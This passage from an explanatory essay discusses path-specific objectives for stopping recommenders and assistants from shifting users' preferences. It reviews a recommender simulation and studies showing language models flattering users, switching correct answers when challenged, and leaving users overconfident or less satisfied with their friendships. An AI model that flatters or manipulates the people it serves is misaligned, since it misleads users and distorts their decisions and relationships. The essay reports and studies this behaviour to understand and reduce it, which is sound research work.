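| Natural drift | Each type of user comes to like its favourite topic slightly more at every step |
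| Fixed state | What users liked at the start |

Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in users' tastes by a similar amount, though the trusted policy slowed it slightly more. The recommenders predicted clicks about as accurately as before. Loyalty, which was an approved path, changed as fast as under ordinary training. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time.

However, tastes still drifted. They drifted even when a recommender chose articles at random, because these users always grow to like what they see. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift, whether or not it has an incentive to, because it shows each user the same topic more often.

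Krueger and colleagues' remedy had the same problem. It moves the recommenders to different users at every step, so that none of them benefits much from having changed its previous users. This slowed learning at first, and drift looked small, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and drift ended up larger.

### Safe from accidents, or from attack

This drift is why Farquhar and colleagues call the environment *unstable*. They compare stability with a distinction from computer security. Having to type "Delete my_repo" before a program erases your files protects you from accidents but not from intruders, while a password protects you from both. Removing a control incentive guards only against deliberate harm, like the intruder's, so it is enough only where accidental harm is already unlikely.

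A single counterexample can prove that a system is unstable, but nobody knows how to prove that one is stable. Farquhar and colleagues treat stability as an empirical question and a matter of degree. They think it might be a reasonable assumption for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. They also say the assumption could fail if the articles that most interest someone, given their present views, are also the ones that radicalise them. A recommender designed only to interest that person would then radicalise them too.

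### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues connect that case to an objection from Armstrong and Gorman (2021). If whatever earns the reward is also correlated with the protected state, an agent can systematically influence that state without any incentive to do so.

Suppose a mobile game chooses each new player's first opponent and makes money when the player buys a weapon. A beginner who loses to an expert with an expensive mace learns something about fighting with maces but also comes to overrate them. The designers score the match as if the beginner's opinion of maces hadn't changed, but let the new skill count. The system must therefore predict what a player would buy after learning to use a mace without coming to overrate it. Because its data contain no such player, the inflated opinion and the new skill explain past purchases equally well. The objective works as intended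 if the system attributes those purchases to the opinion, but if it attributes them to the skill, it will keep sending beginners to lose to experts with maces.

A reader replied that the method still blocks some manipulation, and gave an example in which the system suggests up to five posts in a row and users leave at the first one they don't click. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who does becomes so keen on pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97. With users' opinions held at their starting point, the panda posts count for only about 0.66 clicks, so the system shows cats. The reader also pointed out that if every available post changes people's opinions, their opinions will change whichever posts the system picks.

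Everitt and colleagues, who had proposed the method for recommenders, agreed that a system can influence a variable without having a control incentive. They added "instrumental" to the full term, "instrumental control incentive", to distinguish control as a means from control as a side effect.

An assistant's flattery might be correlated with its competence. Suppose half of a model's draft replies to a spreadsheet question are gushing and half are plain. The gushing drafts contain the right fix 70% of the time and the plain ones 50%, perhaps because the examples the model learned from were both cheerful and good. The path-specific score is 1 for the right fix and 0 otherwise. Under the idealised training described earlier, the share of gushing replies rises from 50% to 57% at an optimisation strength of β = 2. It can't go above 58%, the share of gushing replies among the correct drafts, because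 gushing and plain fixes get the same score. Ordinary training on ratings would have no such ceiling if users liked the gushing.

### What the model had already learned

Even without such a correlation, training on an objective that neither rewards nor penalizes flattery leaves the amount of flattery unchanged, as in the television example. How sycophantic the model is afterward then depends on how sycophantic it was when this training began.

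In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each available stage of training. They tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each family began with a base model, trained only to predict text. Some later versions had been trained on example replies, and others had also been trained on preferences. The researchers took questions from four multiple-choice datasets and asked each question with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". They varied who made the suggestion, how reliable that person was and how strongly they put it.

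A model changes its answer only if the suggestion outweighs its original confidence, so Yao and colleagues measured the two separately. The *gap* is how far the model's own answer *â* leads the suggested answer *x*, in log-odds, and the *push* is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

$$\text{push}=\log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}-\log\frac{p_s(\hat a)}{p_s(x)}$$

Here *p*₀ is the model's probability for an answer without the suggestion, and *p*ₛ is its probability with it. Suppose that without the suggestion, a base model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, a gap of about 1.1 in natural-log probability. A later version gives them 98% and 1%, a gap of about 4.6. If the suggestion shifts the gap by 2 toward the suggested answer in both models, only the base model's answer changes, although both models gave the suggestion the same weight.

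Later training widened the typical gap between the models' first and second choices by a factor of about 2 to 20. As a result, when the suggestion came with the question, released models changed their answers less often than base models, even though the suggestion influenced them no less. A developer who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that training had made the models less open to influence.

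Every base model already deferred to suggestions in the prompt. A professor's claim influenced the models more than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each released model on each dataset, and the direction matched the base model's in 196 of 200 cases. Part of the effect came from simply mentioning a letter, since "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B.

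Giving way in conversation, on the other hand, mostly came from later training. The researchers let each model answer, then replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could measure usually kept a correct answer. The released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and 6 to 52% of their most firmly held ones. Naming a wrong answer was even more effective. "I think the answer is B" changed 12 to 52% of the later models' correct answers when it came before the question, and 61 to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer.

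Sycophancy can appear before preference training, so changing the feedback may not prevent it. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only on example replies gave way most, and preference training then made it give way less. A path-specific objective introduced at the preference stage would have come too late to prevent the habit. If that objective neither rewarded nor penalized giving way, it might also have failed to produce the reduction that ordinary preference training did. In the OLMo 2 family, giving way increased at every stage, so a better objective for the later stages could have helped more.

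These results come from single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions and from two-turn conversations. They don't measure praise, comfort or bad advice, and no real user took part. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) review the common ways of measuring sycophancy, such as giving the model an invented persona, asking whether it is sure, or having another model judge its replies. They criticize the field as a whole because none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive a sycophantic reply. They also object that asking "Are you sure?" can't distinguish sycophancy from a general lack of robustness. They would prefer a more modest name, such as "agreeableness bias", when there is no human evidence.

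More recent work does include users' opinions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an assistant designed to be objective at 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. The ordinary assistant's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of either of two sycophantic versions. People may take the usual amount of flattery for normal courtesy. If so, few would complain about the flattery that remains under an indifferent objective.

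### Are users' minds stable?

Several experiments have tested how sycophantic assistants affect people. In most of them, the researchers prompted a model to be agreeable and did not reward it for its effect on the user. These experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to what flattery could do if it persisted after the incentive was removed.

In the final version of their study, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, assistants endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit readers had agreed that a poster was in the wrong, the assistants took the poster's side 51% of the time. Three experiments with 2,405 people compared a reply that endorsed the person's behaviour with one that disapproved of it. The figures for these experiments are differences on seven-point scales.

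| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one. Neither the tone of the reply nor telling people that it came from an AI made a significant difference to either measure in the table. Removing the warmth but keeping the endorsement would therefore have changed very little.

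Every group in these experiments received advice, so the results can't show whether the effect came from endorsement or disapproval. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply, but found that people often read it as approval.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without advice and got a more reassuring result. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much to give away and how to update a belief. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

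The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by all of the study's measures, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from their leanings. The gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who decided alone. On questions with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

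With the more sycophantic chatbot, supportive considerations rose to 77% and the benefit disappeared, leaving people's choices about as far apart as if they had decided alone. So sycophancy did influence people, but the useful information in the ordinary chatbot's replies outweighed it. The balance of arguments was the best predictor of the effect on choices, and flattering language was the worst. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding about tone, and it counts against an objective that excludes only the path through mood.

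The two studies differ in their control groups and in how much the chatbot could tell users. A chatbot can offer plenty of information about investing or taxes, but it has little information about a quarrel beyond what the user has said. Information was also scarce in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), where people talked to a chatbot while trying to discover a hidden rule. A popular chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident but brought them no closer to the rule.

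That can happen to someone who reasons correctly but trusts the assistant too much. Suppose you are 60% sure of an idea and think you would hear a supporting argument twice as often if it were right as if it were wrong. After three such arguments, you should be 92% sure. But if the assistant would have supported the idea either way, you should still be 60% sure.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on stability. In its longest study, 1,364 Americans either had no AI sessions or discussed personal problems in 12 sessions over three weeks with an assistant that was affirming, neutral or challenging. The researchers told the affirming assistant to support users' views but did not reward it for affecting their friendships. Its users still ended up less satisfied with their real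 social interactions than users of the neutral assistant (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute much of the drop in satisfaction to users comparing how well the assistant and other people understood them. Users of the neutral assistant felt better understood by people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, but with the affirming assistant the difference was only 0.13. The effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and people spent as much time with others as before. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the affirming assistant didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with a neutral one did.

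People's minds therefore seem fairly stable when they make decisions the assistant is well informed about, and less stable when they judge their own conduct or relationships. Nobody has run such an experiment with an assistant trained on a path-specific objective, and three weeks is short compared with how long people use these products.

### Adding a penalty on influence

If some drift remains after the incentive is removed, a developer could also subtract the impact penalty described earlier, weighted by λ, from the path-specific score. In the recommender simulation, a heavy enough penalty would discourage showing people the same topic repeatedly. Ward and colleagues suggest combining path-specific objectives with other methods to deal with echo chambers, but warn that an impact penalty brings back some of the bad incentives, since the agent again gains by keeping people as they are.

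Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that penalising an assistant for changing users' choices might favour sycophancy. Compared with the choices people made without a chatbot, the ordinary chatbot moved each group of users by about 0.11 standard deviations on average, towards better answers where there were any. The more sycophantic chatbot moved them by about 0.02. If the penalty were λ per standard deviation of these averages, it would be 0.11λ for the ordinary chatbot and 0.02λ for the sycophantic one. This is only an illustration, because a real penalty would apply to individuals, whose movements can cancel out in an average, but agreeing with people is still an easy way to leave their decisions unchanged.

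The choice of default also affects which replies are penalized. If the default is the state a user would have reached after an informative reply from a trusted model, an assistant is penalized for merely agreeing with the user, but also for correcting one of the trusted model's mistakes.

The penalty also treats every change alike, whether someone is giving up a friend or a conspiracy theory. A developer could penalise only the bad changes, such as falling satisfaction with friends, but would then have to say which changes are bad. Delicate states are hard to reward because of this same difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues had no corrected score to check the recommenders in their simulation against, since they didn't know what users' tastes ought to be.

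A company could leave the penalty out of training and instead run trials like Ibrahim and colleagues', in which one group uses the assistant and another does not, and withdraw any version that seemed to harm people. Training would then not reward the assistant for keeping its users from changing. Withdrawing versions is still selection, like copying the best recommenders in the simulation, but choosing among a few versions gives a model much less opportunity to exploit flaws in the measure than thousands of training steps do.

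A company could train every version of its assistant with a path-specific objective and then undo that work by releasing whichever version brought the most people back. In the simulation, the incentive to change users' tastes came from the score used to select which recommenders survived, and the path-specific objective worked by changing that score. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people were 13% more inclined to return to the assistant that endorsed what they had done. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so commercial selection might not increase flattery without limit, but it could still favour an assistant that flatters about as much as today's do.
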